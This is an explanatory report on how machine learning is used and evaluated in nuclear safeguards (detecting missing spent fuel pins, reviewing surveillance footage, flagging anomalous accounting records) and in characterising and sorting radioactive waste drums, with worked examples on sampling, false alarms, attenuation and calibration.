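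1 − (1 − n/N)^r

In an invented pond of 500 assemblies, ten of them incomplete, a random sample of 100 would give a detection probability of about 89%.

Inspectors need a lot of time to have a high probability of detecting missing spent fuel. In the bulletin of ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) calculated sampling plans for several ponds. For one with 2,500 assemblies, a 90% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours of measurement, which they called unrealistic. The most sensitive instrument accounted for most of that time. An ML model that could extract more information from a quick measurement would therefore be useful, especially before operators move fuel into dry storage casks, where inspectors can't easily reach it.

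### Replaced pins in simulated assemblies

Rossa and Borella, of the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN, tested whether ML could estimate the share of pins replaced in a fuel assembly. Their full paper, in the same ESARDA bulletin, describes 304 simulated assemblies. Of these, 196 were intact and covered every combination of seven initial enrichments, seven levels of burnup (the energy the fuel had produced) and four cooling times. The other 108 combined 12 replacement patterns with nine kinds of fuel. In these patterns, stainless steel dummies replaced 15% to 50% of the pins.

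The simulated detectors sat around the outside of the assembly and inside it, in tubes that normally guide the reactor's control rods. They measured gamma rays and neutrons in three energy ranges. The researchers averaged the readings over central, peripheral and external positions, which gave 12 numbers per assembly. The model used these numbers to classify the share of pins replaced as 0%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% or 50%.

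They compared 17 models from four families. A decision tree applies a series of thresholds to the readings. Discriminant analysis and support vector machines draw boundaries between the categories, and a nearest-neighbour model picks the category most common among the most similar training examples. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models for an assembly measured in air, using readings of one type of radiation at a time from all detector positions.

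| Model | Thermal (slow) neutrons | Fast neutrons | Gamma rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, up to 10 splits | 70.4% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Linear discriminant | 71.1% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Cubic support vector machine | 91.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour, 1 example | 83.6% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours, 100 examples | 64.5% | 73.4% | 67.4% |

The choice of detector mattered a great deal. With gamma readings alone, nine of the 17 models classified every assembly correctly, both in air and under water. Adding other types of reading helped little in most cases. Under water, which Rossa and Borella consider the more realistic setting, no single type of detector gave a perfect result from outside the assembly.

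A model that answered "intact" every time would score the 64.5% in the bottom row, since 196 of the 304 assemblies were intact. A vote among 100 neighbours does nearly the same, because each category of replaced pins has too few examples to win the vote. The baseline for judging any accuracy in this study is therefore 64.5%.

The perfect scores also don't show how well the models would recognise a new replacement pattern. Rossa and Borella divided the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four. Each pattern appeared nine times in the data, so a model tested on a pattern had almost certainly seen it in training, with different fuel. Rossa and Borella report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the weaker models made most of their errors on the smaller replacements.

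Later studies attempted harder tasks. *Comparison of machine learning models for the detection of partial defects* tested decision trees and nearest neighbours with three detector systems, again on simulated data. Rossa and Borella (2022), in *Improvements on the Detection of Partial Defects in Spent Fuel*, tried to find the exact number of replaced pins and their positions, using more than 1,000 virtual assemblies. Their models got the number right in more than 80% of cases, but locating the pins remained difficult.

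Al-dbissi, Rossa and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of diversions in spent PWR fuel assemblies by PDET signatures*, used neural networks to analyse simulated fuel assemblies. One network put 96.5% of the assemblies in the right category for the share of fuel diverted. Another reconstructed the exact pattern of replaced pins for 57.5% of the assemblies, and many of its wrong answers still gave useful information about the pattern.

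An inspector may not need the exact pattern of replaced pins, because knowing the right region of the assembly would be enough to direct a closer measurement. *Reconstructing patterns of missing fuel pins in PWR spent nuclear fuel assemblies* reports that a network identified that region in 90% of cases. But the network was better at recognising intact pins than replaced ones, and its performance on replaced pins varied substantially between scenarios despite strong overall scores.

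### Measurements on real assemblies

All these ML results come from simulations, although researchers tested a prototype of one of the detector systems at a Swedish spent fuel store in January 2015. Work on real fuel has gone further with passive gamma emission tomography, which the IAEA has approved for inspections. Detectors rotate around an assembly under water, and software reconstructs a cross-section from their readings, much as in a medical scan. The reconstruction is difficult because each pin is intensely radioactive and the pins absorb many of the gamma rays. *Quantitative Imaging and Automated Fuel Pin Identification for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) combines physical modelling with ML to improve the image, identify missing pins automatically and estimate each pin's activity.

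*Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) describes cases that such software must handle. In one assembly, the algorithm marked several rods as abnormal that were present but had a lower burnup than their neighbours. A separate image of how strongly each part of the assembly absorbed gamma rays showed that the rods were there. In another case, the corner rods looked slightly smaller than nearby rods and sat a little out of line, so the researchers planned to revise the software's assumptions about that type of assembly.

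In Rossa and Borella's simulations, by contrast, all the genuine pins in an assembly had the same composition. Such data contain no ordinary variation between pins, so a model trained on them could misclassify that variation as a sign of diversion. Measurements on many real, intact assemblies would at least show how often that happens.

### Reviewing surveillance images

Safeguards cameras produce far more images than inspectors can study closely, and very few show anything relevant. According to Shoman's 2024 overview, Sandia National Laboratories trained an anomaly detection algorithm to flag unusual segments of video, then passed the algorithm to the IAEA.

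The IAEA now uses deep learning (ML with many-layered neural networks) to review some surveillance images. In the year to June 2025, it authorised this at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reports that the method saves inspectors substantial time but gives no miss rate. It is unclear whether the Sandia algorithm is part of this system. The IAEA describes its technique as object detection, which finds particular kinds of object in an image rather than flagging departures from normal behaviour.

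The agency also plans to add the European Commission's camera tool to its review software. Because that tool needs a separate model for each camera and area, labelling images could take up much of the time inspectors hoped to save. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues reduce that work with software that selects the images whose labels would improve the model most, a method called active learning, and copies an inspector's label to similar images. The Joint Research Centre describes quick initial training on limited data, followed by a long period of testing with inspectors.

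The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on an expert workshop, states that AI cannot replace the agency's inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, which are judgments about whether a state has kept its commitments. According to slides from an IAEA technical meeting, surveillance models also need to penalise false negatives, the events they fail to flag. Developers can do this by making a missed event count for more than a false alarm during training, although the model will then usually raise more false alarms.

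### False alarms when real events are rare

Even a very good filter produces mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare enough. In an invented example, cameras record a million images, ten of which show an undeclared movement. A filter that flags 99% of those ten and 0.1% of the rest will raise about ten real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

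The filter could still save much of the work. If an inspector spent five seconds on each image, a full review would take about 1,400 hours. Checking the 1,010 flagged images for a minute each would take about 17 hours. If the developers made the filter more sensitive, so that it missed fewer events but flagged 1% of the ordinary images, the inspector would have 10,000 false alarms to check. That would take about 167 hours, still far less than a full review. It therefore makes sense in image review to accept many more false alarms in order to miss fewer events.

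A thousand false alarms a year would be unworkable if each one required an inspector to visit a plant or an operator to stop moving fuel. A filter is worth having if people can check its alarms quickly and it misses no more than they would on their own. Human reviewers also miss things, particularly after hours of uneventful footage, so the filter should be compared with their actual performance. The comparison should also allow for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

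The number of misses is hard to measure. If the filter in the example missed all ten images, a random check of 10,000 unflagged images would have less than a 10% chance of finding any of them. Movements that operators declare are better test cases, because a declared transfer of fuel can look the same on camera as an undeclared one and happens much more often. Inspectors can estimate the filter's miss rate, at least for that kind of movement, by checking whether it flagged each declared transfer.

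Overall accuracy is almost useless here. The filter in the example is 99.9% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. Branney, Muhammad and colleagues (2021) warn of this problem in *Field Test of a Machine Learning Technique for Safeguards Assessment*, when describing an earlier trial by Savannah River and Sandia national laboratories in which models classified activity at an imaginary plant as normal, misuse or diversion, using fabricated data from more than 50 sensors. To guard against misleading scores, the team also tested the models with labelling rules that gave extra weight to the most important sensors, and accuracy exceeded 99%.

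Another reason for caution about that figure is that the team assigned the labels using its own rules, based mainly on whether the sum of the sensor signals passed certain thresholds. The models then had to learn those rules from the same signals. Their success shows that they can learn such rules, but not that the rules would detect a real diversion.

The follow-up at a US fuel fabrication plant was meant to provide better evidence. Researchers wanted a model to identify cylinders in camera images, learn their usual movements and flag unusual movements. In 2021 they were still training it to recognise the cylinders. Security rules excluded cameras with Wi-Fi, and the team had to overcome the operator's concerns about having any cameras in the plant.

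### Accounting records and reactor data

Operators record every receipt, shipment and transfer of nuclear material, and these records may also contain signs of diversion. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Nuclear Material Accounting Data from Irradiation and Reprocessing*, researchers at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory analysed transactions from a domestic accounting system. They turned each transaction, including categories such as its type, into a list of numbers. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of those numbers that account for most of the variation between records.

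Typical transactions lose little information when analysts reduce them to these combinations. If x is the original record and x̂ is the version rebuilt from the main components, the loss is

Q = ‖x − x̂‖²

the squared distance between the two. A high Q means that the values in a record do not fit together in the usual way, even if each value is plausible by itself. For example, a quantity might be normal for the plant but not for that type of transfer. To test the method, the researchers scrambled real records to create erroneous ones and measured how much Q rose.

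This approach examines each transaction separately, but a diversion might show up only in an item's history. In another account of the Oak Ridge work, Adams, Drescher and colleagues (2020) therefore turned the records into a graph, with inventory items as nodes and transactions as links. Analysts can use the graph to follow an item through the whole process and to separate what happened to the material from quirks of the record-keeping. The researchers used graph neural networks to summarise the graph's structure and adapted the statistical tests for unusual records to work on it.

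The abstracts of this work give no detection or false-alarm rates. Scrambled records also resemble clerical mistakes more than deliberate falsification, because someone who falsifies an account has a reason to make it look normal. The most realistic use may be to find errors and choose which entries to check against measurements.

*Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201 nuclear reactor digital twin* uses a research reactor's operating data instead of accounts. It applies an isolation forest, the algorithm that Sandia used in its later reprocessing studies, to data from the reactor's digital twin. The algorithm detected six anomalies, all caused by deliberate changes in reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away. The paper reports 99% accuracy in identifying departures from normal operation.

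That figure has the same weakness as an image filter's accuracy. If the system classified one reading per second and all its errors were false alarms, a 1% error rate would mean 864 false alarms a day. The researchers propose using the method to supplement detection based on reactor physics.

### Diverters who adapt

Developers of most ML systems can assume that future cases will resemble past ones, but a diverter can choose a method because the system is bad at detecting it. Accuracy measured on a fixed set of scenarios is an average that depends on how often each scenario appears in the set. Suppose a test contains ten methods of diversion in equal numbers, and a detector catches every case of nine methods but only 20% of cases of the tenth. Its average detection rate is 92%, but it would catch only 20% of attempts by someone who knew which method it detects worst and used that one.

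Inspectors need to know the lowest detection probability across all the methods open to a diverter. No list of scenarios can fully establish that figure. Rossa and Borella describe the number of ways to divert pins from an assembly as practically infinite, and they simulated 12. Sandia's enrichment study showed that a classifier can fail completely on a pattern of loss missing from its training data. Adding more scenarios helps, and developers should report the worst result as well as the average.

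Random inspection gives some protection even if inspectors cannot predict the diverter's choice, because a diverter who acts before they choose their sample cannot know which assemblies to leave alone. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues applied this idea by requiring their sampling plans to reach the target detection probability for every strategy they considered, instead of on average. However, the guarantee covered only those strategies. For ponds with two classes of fuel, a plan designed for 90% reached only about 88% for one strategy. A few more measurements brought the probability back to 90% for every strategy they had considered, but a more detailed list of strategies included one for which it was 89.8%.

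Random selection also cannot make up for an instrument that fails to recognise what it measures. If the instrument recognises an incomplete assembly with probability p, the earlier formula becomes

1 − (1 − p × n/N)^r

For the hypothetical pond of 500 assemblies, lowering p from 1 to 0.5 reduces the detection probability from 89% to 65%. If p is zero for a particular method, the detection probability is zero whatever the sample size.

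Independent measurements address that problem. If two methods each miss a given diversion 20% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. The misses are more likely to be unrelated if the methods rely on different physical signs, such as a seal on a cask and the radiation from the fuel inside. Two ML models trained on the same simulation may share its errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. For dry storage, the IAEA has approved a dual system of containment and surveillance at a facility in Brazil, and it regards advanced technology and better randomisation as key to effective safeguards. If inspectorates use ML to decide which items to examine, they will need to keep part of the selection random, or the model's choices could become predictable.

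## Estimating what a waste package contains from radiation measurements

The records for an old waste drum may be missing or wrong, whereas a spent fuel assembly comes with a declaration that inspectors can check. Opening the drum to take samples is slow and exposes workers to radiation, and a few samples may miss the most radioactive item inside. Waste producers therefore often measure the radiation from outside and use it to calculate what the drum contains. The calculation depends on assumptions about where the radioactive material is and what surrounds it. Many proposed uses of ML are meant to improve those assumptions or reduce how many are needed.

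### From counts to activity

Gamma spectrometry starts from the peaks each radionuclide produces in the spectrum. Caesium-137 has one useful peak, at 662 keV (kiloelectronvolts, a unit of energy), while europium-152 has many.

The analyst begins by counting the gamma rays in a peak. Some counts at that energy have other causes, such as higher-energy gamma rays that left only part of their energy in the detector. The analyst estimates this background from the spectrum on either side of the peak and subtracts it. ML can help reduce this background. Lennon (2026), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Enhancing γ-ray Spectrometry in Nuclear Fusion*, trained a neural network to recognise the pulses that scattered gamma rays produce in a detector. Removing those pulses cut the scattered background by 97%.

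The remaining net count leads to the activity, the number of decays per second, which analysts measure in becquerels (Bq):

activity = net counts ÷ (time × emission probability × efficiency × transmission)

The emission probability is the share of decays that produce a gamma ray of that energy. Efficiency is the share of those gamma rays that the detector would register in the peak if nothing lay between it and the source. Efficiency depends on the detector and its distance from the source. Transmission is the share of gamma rays that get through the waste without being absorbed or scattered.

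Suppose a detector registers 10,000 net counts from caesium-137 in 1,000 seconds, with an efficiency of one in 10,000. The emission probability is about 85%, so if transmission were 100%, the activity would be about 118,000 Bq. The count is fairly accurate, with random variation of only about 1%, but transmission is much harder to establish.

### Absorption in the waste

For gamma rays of one energy in a uniform material, the transmission is

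T = e^(−μd)

where d is the distance travelled through the material and μ, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the material stops them. For water and 662 keV gamma rays, μ is about 0.086 per centimetre. A 200-litre drum has a radius of about 28 cm. If it is full of material with water's density and composition, about 9% of the gamma rays from a source at the centre reach the edge unabsorbed. Nearly all of them do so from a source just inside the wall that faces the detector.

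The same 10,000 counts could therefore come from 118,000 Bq near the wall or about 1.3 million Bq at the centre, an elevenfold difference. This calculation leaves out scattering and geometric effects, such as the greater distance from the detector to the centre.

Turning the drum during the count reduces the difference to about sixfold under the same simplifications, because a source near the wall then spends half the time on the far side. Denser waste increases the difference, which would be about 27-fold in a drum of sand that does not turn.

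Conventional methods usually assume that the activity is either spread evenly or concentrated at one point, and that the waste has the same density throughout. Casas-Molina, Laloy and colleagues point out in *3D Activity reconstruction from Angular Gamma Scanning via variational Bayes* that these assumptions lead to biased results and unreliable uncertainties if the contents are very uneven, which is common in old waste.

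A radionuclide with several peaks gives some information about depth, because waste absorbs low-energy gamma rays more strongly than high-energy ones. In the drum of water, about 1% of europium-152's 122 keV gamma rays would reach the edge from the centre, compared with 19% of those at 1,408 keV. A weak low-energy peak and a strong high-energy one therefore suggest a source deep inside. This comparison is not possible for caesium-137, which has only one useful peak.

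### Searching for contents that fit the measurements

Casas-Molina and colleagues used a Bayesian method to test how much this difference matters. Such a method starts with a range of possible contents and a probability for each. It calculates the counts that each possibility would produce and raises the probability of the possibilities that fit the measured counts. It produces a range of plausible activities with a probability attached, instead of one best estimate.

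Researchers simulated a 220-litre drum of sand and a detector that scanned it at 15 heights and 12 angles, giving 180 readings for each peak. The method had to estimate the activity in about 32,000 small cubes, which meant that many arrangements of activity could fit the readings. They tried four: activity spread evenly, a hot spot in either of two places, and a radioactive rod.

With caesium-137, the method's range included the true total for the even drum and one of the hot spots. The method greatly underestimated the total for the other hot spot and the rod because it placed the activity near the wall, where less is needed to produce the measured counts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for people who later handle the drum.

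With seven peaks from europium-152, the range included the true total in all four cases, although the estimates still tended to be low. The conventional averaging method gave results outside that range.

These are favourable conditions. The researchers assumed that they knew the absorption in every part of the drum, and chose different starting probabilities for the even drum and for the others. They argue that the need for several peaks should not be a serious obstacle, because real waste usually contains several radionuclides. Software can analyse all their peaks together if the radionuclides occur in the same proportions throughout the drum, which may not be true of a drum that holds rubbish from several buildings.

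The study also compared the measured counts with those the fitted model predicted, a check that operators could use on a real drum. For caesium-137 in the hot spots and the rod, the model's predictions were too low where the readings were highest. An operator who saw such a mismatch would know to distrust the result. However, the mismatch also appeared for the hot spot whose estimated total was right, so operators can't use the check to judge how wrong an estimate is.

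### Fast substitutes for slow simulations

Methods of this kind need the detector's efficiency for sources at many places in the drum. Analysts can calculate it by simulating the paths of individual gamma rays, but this takes a long time. To save time, they run a limited number of simulations and fit a surrogate, a fast model that estimates the results for other cases. Casas-Molina and colleagues trained a small neural network on 20,000 simulated cases. Lennon's network for the same purpose gave efficiencies within 6% of the full simulation and cut the computing time by 99%. That error is small compared with the effect of not knowing where the source is.

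A surrogate is reliable only for cases similar to those in its training data. CEA (2022), the French atomic energy commission, fitted one to 500 simulated cases for its MADAGASCAR drum-measuring device. CEA's published range of validity for the device covers drums of 100 or 200 litres, activities up to 200 billion Bq and bulk densities below 0.4 (water is 1). The drum of water in the earlier example would fall outside that range.

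A limit on bulk density is useful because an operator can check it by weighing the drum, but it doesn't exclude every difficult drum. A 20 kg block of steel adds only 0.1 g/cm³ to the bulk density of a 200-litre drum, so a drum of light rubbish could contain one and still pass. If the block were a cube, it would stop about 98% of the caesium gamma rays from a source at its centre.

IRAWAMA (improvement of radiological waste characterisation with Bayesian machine learning), a method published in December 2025, treats the density of the waste as unknown. Its developers applied it to a 200-litre drum in QUANTOM, a device that measures drums with germanium detectors. They simulated the detector signals for many drums with randomly chosen activities, radionuclide positions and waste densities, then trained a Bayesian ML model on the results. Given a new spectrum, the model estimates the activities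 and positions, and the likely error of each estimate.

The developers then tested the trained model on many more simulated drums, comparing its estimates with the true values. They concluded that it could significantly reduce the uncertainty about activity and position, and that its error estimates were reliable even when the density distribution was unknown. They do not quantify the improvement in their summary. Because the test drums were also simulated, the results don't show how well the model would work on a drum unlike any in the simulation, such as one with an unexpected lump of metal.

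*Probabilistic modeling of heterogeneous radioactive waste for uranium radioactivity quantification* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar combination of surrogate and Bayesian methods, intended for uranium waste whose shape, chemical composition or distribution of activity is poorly known. *Comparative Study of Analytical and Machine Learning Models for Gamma Source Localization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) focuses on locating sources in drums. Its neural network improved on an analytical model by 21% to 70% in three comparisons.

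### Single values and calibrated intervals

Many ML models output a single number, and their developers report the average error on test data. Suppose a model estimates a drum's activity at 100 million Bq and has an average error of 10%. For the rare drum with a source deep inside, the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten, and the user could not tell this from the output. An interval of 60 to 900 million Bq would show the user how uncertain the estimate is. For a drum near a disposal limit, that uncertainty could justify measuring for longer or taking a sample.

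An interval is useful only if its stated probability is right. A model is calibrated if its 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. To check this, developers must count how often the intervals contain the true value in many cases where they know it.

*Bayesian approach for uncertainty quantification of hybrid spectral unmixing in γ-ray spectrometry* (Phan, Bobin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on simulated spectra. The method builds on the statistical fit that outperformed ML in *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification*, from the same laboratory. Steel around a source changes the radionuclide signatures that the fit relies on, so a small ML model adjusts them. This model was trained on simulations with steel up to 30 mm thick. The fit then estimates the number of counts from each radionuclide.

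The researchers compared two ways of calculating intervals with a stated probability of 95.4%. An approximation that assumes the possible values follow a bell curve takes less than a tenth of a second, while a sampling method without that assumption takes several minutes. For each of 500 mixtures of cobalt-60 and natural background, the researchers simulated 500 spectra and counted how many intervals contained the true value. The table gives the results for four of the mixtures.

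| Counts from cobalt-60 | Counts from background | Quick approximation, cobalt-60 | Quick approximation, effect of the steel | Sampling, cobalt-60 | Sampling, effect of the steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,746 | 3,782 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 1,884 | 1,608 | 93.6% | 88.4% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| 4,374 | 6,346 | 96.2% | 98.4% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 109 | 372 | 84.6% | 61.8% | 98.4% | 97.0% |

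With 500 spectra, a well-calibrated method's intervals would usually contain the true count between about 93.5% and 97.3% of the time, allowing for chance. Both methods did well in the top row. In the bottom row, which had few counts, the quick approximation's intervals missed the true cobalt-60 count about three times as often as they should have. The sampling method's intervals contained it slightly too often, so they were a little wider than necessary.

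Users can detect most such failures with a simple rule. A count can't be negative, so if the estimate minus three standard deviations falls below zero, the bell curve includes impossible values and the user should switch to sampling. This rule misses some failures when the background greatly exceeds the counts from the radionuclide. Phan and colleagues apply a similar rule to the effect of the steel.

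More counts do not always improve calibration. At around 100,000 counts, the coverage of both methods' intervals began to depart from 95.4%. The random error was by then so small that the ML model's slight errors, which the intervals did not account for, began to matter. The estimates remained close to the true values. The intervals also left out other sources of error, including uncertainty in the detector's efficiency, so a full interval for the activity would be wider.

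Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration for one type of waste. If a test contains 90 light drums and 10 dense ones, a model whose intervals contain the true value for every light drum but only half of the dense ones will still achieve 95% coverage. Developers should therefore report calibration separately for different densities and arrangements of activity. They should also report the width of the intervals, because an interval that runs from zero to more than any drum could hold always contains the true value but is useless.

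### Nuclides that emit few gamma rays

Even a perfect gamma measurement would miss much of what a disposal site's operator needs to know about a package. Many important long-lived radionuclides emit alpha particles, beta particles or weak radiation that does not escape the package. Laboratories can measure these radionuclides by chemically separating the elements in a sample, but this is impractical for large numbers of packages.

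The usual solution is a scaling factor, which relates a radionuclide that is hard to measure to one that is easy to measure. Laboratory staff analyse samples from one type of waste for both and establish the relationship between them. For every other package of that waste, they measure the easy radionuclide from outside and calculate the other:

hard-to-measure activity = scaling factor × easy-to-measure activity

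Suppose samples of metal waste from a reactor contain half as much nickel-63 activity as cobalt-60 activity. A drum with 10 million Bq of cobalt-60 would then contain about 5 million Bq of nickel-63. Any error in the cobalt estimate, such as from misjudging the absorption in the drum, makes the nickel estimate wrong by the same factor.

The ratio also changes with time, because cobalt-60 has a half-life of about 5.3 years and nickel-63 has one of about 100 years. After 21 years, a sixteenth of the cobalt and about 86% of the nickel would remain, and the scaling factor would have risen from 0.5 to about 7. An analyst can't correct for this change without knowing the age of the waste.

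The IAEA's *Determination and Use of Scaling Factors for Waste Characterization* (2009) describes the scaling factor method as widely accepted by waste producers and regulators. It also examines what can change the ratios between radionuclides, including damaged fuel and differences in how easily radionuclides dissolve or evaporate. A common criterion accepts a scaling factor if its results are within a factor of ten of laboratory measurements. Deliberately high estimates only partly compensate for this imprecision because, according to the IAEA, they can use up a repository's permitted amount of a radionuclide before the repository is physically full.

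A scaling factor is a simple model with one input. An ML model could use measurements of several gamma-emitting radionuclides, or the history of the waste, and estimate the error of each prediction. *Statistical learning approaches applied to the calculation of scaling factors* describes work of this kind on waste from particle accelerators. It predicts the activity of radionuclides that are hard to measure, quantifies the prediction errors and sets criteria for sorting the waste.

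### Simulated waste from particle accelerators

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a lot of equipment that became radioactive near its accelerators. Sampling and laboratory analysis are too expensive to provide the large data sets that ML needs. CERN instead uses its program ActiWiz, which calculates all the radionuclides in an item within seconds from how it was irradiated. CERN's *Machine Learning and Radiological Characterization* describes how staff start with details from the laboratory's tracking system for radioactive equipment, such as where an item was and how long ago it left. They vary these details at random, run thousands of simulations and train models on the results.

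In one of the three applications CERN gives, the models help set criteria for the clearance of electric cables, which means releasing them from regulatory control because their radioactivity is low enough. The models learn from simulated cables how quantities that are easy to measure relate to the full list of radionuclides.

Another application replaces gamma spectrometry with a dose-rate measurement for medium-level waste. A dose-rate meter is quick to use, but it gives one number for all the radiation, with no information about energy. That number can be enough if the item's history determines which radionuclides it contains and in what proportions, because then only the total amount is unknown. But if the records are wrong, a dose rate is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

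CERN also uses models to detect unexpected materials in waste packages from their gamma spectra. This could partly offset that weakness, because a metal missing from the records can produce radionuclides that the recorded materials would not. The check is only possible for packages that still go through spectrometry, but a site that switched to dose rates could keep measuring the spectra of a random selection to estimate how often its records are wrong.

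CERN calls these applications promising but gives no error rates for them. Its approach also has a different basis from the ordinary scaling factor. ISO's standard for scaling factors at nuclear power plants (ISO, 2007), confirmed as current in 2023, covers factors based on measurements and, according to ISO's description, excludes those based only on theory. A nuclear site that trained a model only on simulated waste would therefore probably need to justify it another way, most obviously by comparing its predictions with samples.

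Other organisations are adopting ActiWiz. CERN has licensed it to ARRONAX, which works closely with the French waste agency. The program should be most useful where good records exist, because it has to start from the item's history.

### The shortage of drums with known contents

A simulated drum has exactly known contents, but very few real drums do. Laboratories build mock-up drums by placing sources of known activity in a known filling. Measuring these drums tests the real detector and its electronics, but the filling is usually more uniform than real waste. The only full check on an actual waste drum is to open it and analyse everything inside, and even these laboratory results have errors.

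The few published exercises are correspondingly small. *Probabilistic radwaste characterization* (2023) reports on one from the European Union project CHANCE that used five combinations of mock-up drum and source position. The researchers combined gamma spectrometry with neutron counting and calorimetry, which measures the heat that radioactive decay gives off. Five cases can reveal gross errors but are too few to establish calibration. If a model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 70% of the time, they would still have a 17% chance of containing it in all five cases.

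Combining methods is useful because each has different weaknesses. Absorption in the waste affects gamma-ray measurements much more than measurements of total heat, so a large disagreement between the two can reveal a hidden source. *First steps towards productionizing probabilistic radwaste characterization* later combined gamma scanning with two neutron methods, but only in a simulation.

Commercial products are being developed even though evidence from real drums is scarce. *AI for NDA Field Measurements* (Villani, 2026), a set of slides for a users' conference in June 2026, describes the instrument maker Mirion's plans to use neural networks for drum measurement. The software would use spectra taken from several angles as the drum turns, along with what the operator knows about the waste. Mirion aimed to release a version for two of its systems by the end of 2026. Villani argued that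 the efficiency models supplied with current software are often wrong and that current uncertainty estimates are too high, which can be very costly. The slides contain no test results, so they do not show whether the new software's uncertainty intervals would be narrower and still calibrated.

Better estimates would be most useful for old waste, but developers have the least training data for it. At Sellafield in north-west England, operators are emptying silos and ponds that hold decades of debris from spent fuel. *Remote analytical techniques for characterisation of fuel derived materials*, Sellafield Ltd's 2025 call for new techniques, describes one silo in which metal fuel cladding has partly corroded into sludge under water. Both materials can generate hydrogen, which can explode, and this limits how much waste can go into each container. Staff rely on a model of where the two materials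 lie and have little confidence in judging the mixed zones by eye. They therefore fill containers on worst-case assumptions, and the company puts the cost of the extra containers at more than £100 million.

Gamma spectrometry alone would not solve this problem, because magnesium cladding and its corrosion product differ chemically but emit the same gamma rays. Elsewhere on the site, trained operators identify items from camera footage. Sellafield Ltd says this method is open to operator bias and does not provide accurate analytical data. In 2025, the company was at an early stage of exploring AI to recognise materials in the images.

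Researchers do not appear to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 in which they estimated the contents of real legacy drums with ML and then opened the drums to check. Sites could gather this evidence when they open old drums to sort or repack them, which they have to do anyway. Before opening each drum, staff could measure it from outside and record the model's interval, then compare that interval with what they find. The drums that sites choose to open may be unusual, so the results would not automatically apply to the rest. But these drums would include corroded, mixed and badly recorded waste, which simulations and mock-ups tend to leave out.

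## Sorting waste and assigning it to a disposal route

Once a site has estimated what a waste item contains, staff assign the item to a category and then to a disposal route, a step the industry calls sentencing. In Britain the category depends mainly on radioactivity per tonne, so an error in the estimated radioactivity can put an item in the wrong category.

### The British categories

Innovate UK's *Sort and Segregate Nuclear Waste* (2020), the specification for a government competition to automate sorting, limits low-level waste to 4 GBq (gigabecquerels, or billion becquerels) of alpha activity and 12 GBq of beta and gamma activity per tonne. Waste above either limit is intermediate-level, unless it produces so much heat that the designers of stores and disposal sites have to allow for it, in which case it is high-level. High-level waste therefore has no numerical activity limit. In Britain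 it exists only at Sellafield.

The table gives the volumes of waste that Innovate UK expected future work to produce and the cost of managing each category. Very low-level waste is the part of low-level waste that can safely go to certain landfill sites.

| Category | Expected volume, m³ | Cost per m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Very low-level | 2,830,000 | £1,000 |
| Low-level | 1,450,000 | £7,500 |
| Intermediate-level | 145,000 | £50,000 |

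Because the limits are averages per tonne, a small object can determine the category of everything packed with it. A drum might hold 190 kg of scrap at 1 GBq per tonne and a 10 kg component at 500 GBq per tonne. Its contents average 26 GBq per tonne, so the drum is intermediate-level waste. Removing the component leaves 190 kg of scrap that is well within the low-level limits.

### What disposal sites add

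Waste in the right category can still fail the acceptance criteria of the store, treatment plant or disposal site meant to receive it. Many of these criteria concern chemistry or mechanics instead of radioactivity. Innovate UK lists several for British sites. Reactive metals can produce hydrogen when they touch the alkaline water in grout, so a consignment to the national Low Level Waste Repository must contain less than 10 m² of bare reactive metal surface. Free liquids are forbidden. Staff must pierce aerosol cans, which might otherwise explode. A consignment may include at most 10 kg of loose asbestos. Wellington boots must take up less than 20% of the height of a drum bound for the compactor. Lead must be kept to a minimum because it distorts gamma measurements of the drum's other contents.

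A radiation detector cannot check most of these criteria. Sellafield has hundreds of old drums that fail them, some because they contain a single scaffold pole or aerosol can, others because something inside blocks the radiation and prevents a measurement. Workers in air-fed suits would have to unpack them.

Repository staff do not open containers when they arrive, so they are also unlikely to see a mistake, and the sender's records have to be right. In 2020 Sellafield was sending out 650 m³ of low-level and very low-level waste a month, and Innovate UK found that many of the decisions there relied on judgement. Staff typed the history, dose rates and dimensions into a database, usually for a whole pallet or bag, and a committee chose the route from photographs and descriptions. People estimated surface area and material by eye, although the criteria depend on both.

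### Why mixed waste goes to the higher category

Leaving mixed waste unsorted is the simplest way to avoid sending intermediate-level waste to a low-level site. According to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste*, British sites currently classify all mixed waste as intermediate-level or treat it as plutonium-contaminated material. This also protects workers, because sorting by hand is hazardous.

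Waste would be better sorted where it arises, but the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's contract notice *Autonomous Waste Sorting and Segregation (Auto-SAS)* (2024) explains that safety measures and shortages of staff, time and space often prevent this. A worker in a protective suit may do only one or two hours of productive work in an eight-hour shift. At Oldbury, a closed nuclear power station in south-west England, staff sorted two to six drums of intermediate-level waste a day, with mixed drums taking longest. At Sellafield, one crate of contaminated material took two weeks.

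Sorting at Oldbury also cut the number of intermediate-level drums by about half, which shows how much waste the default puts in the wrong category. Sorting old containers elsewhere may bring similar reductions. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a robotic sorting project whose organisers expected that several million legacy containers, some with unknown contents, would need to be cut open.

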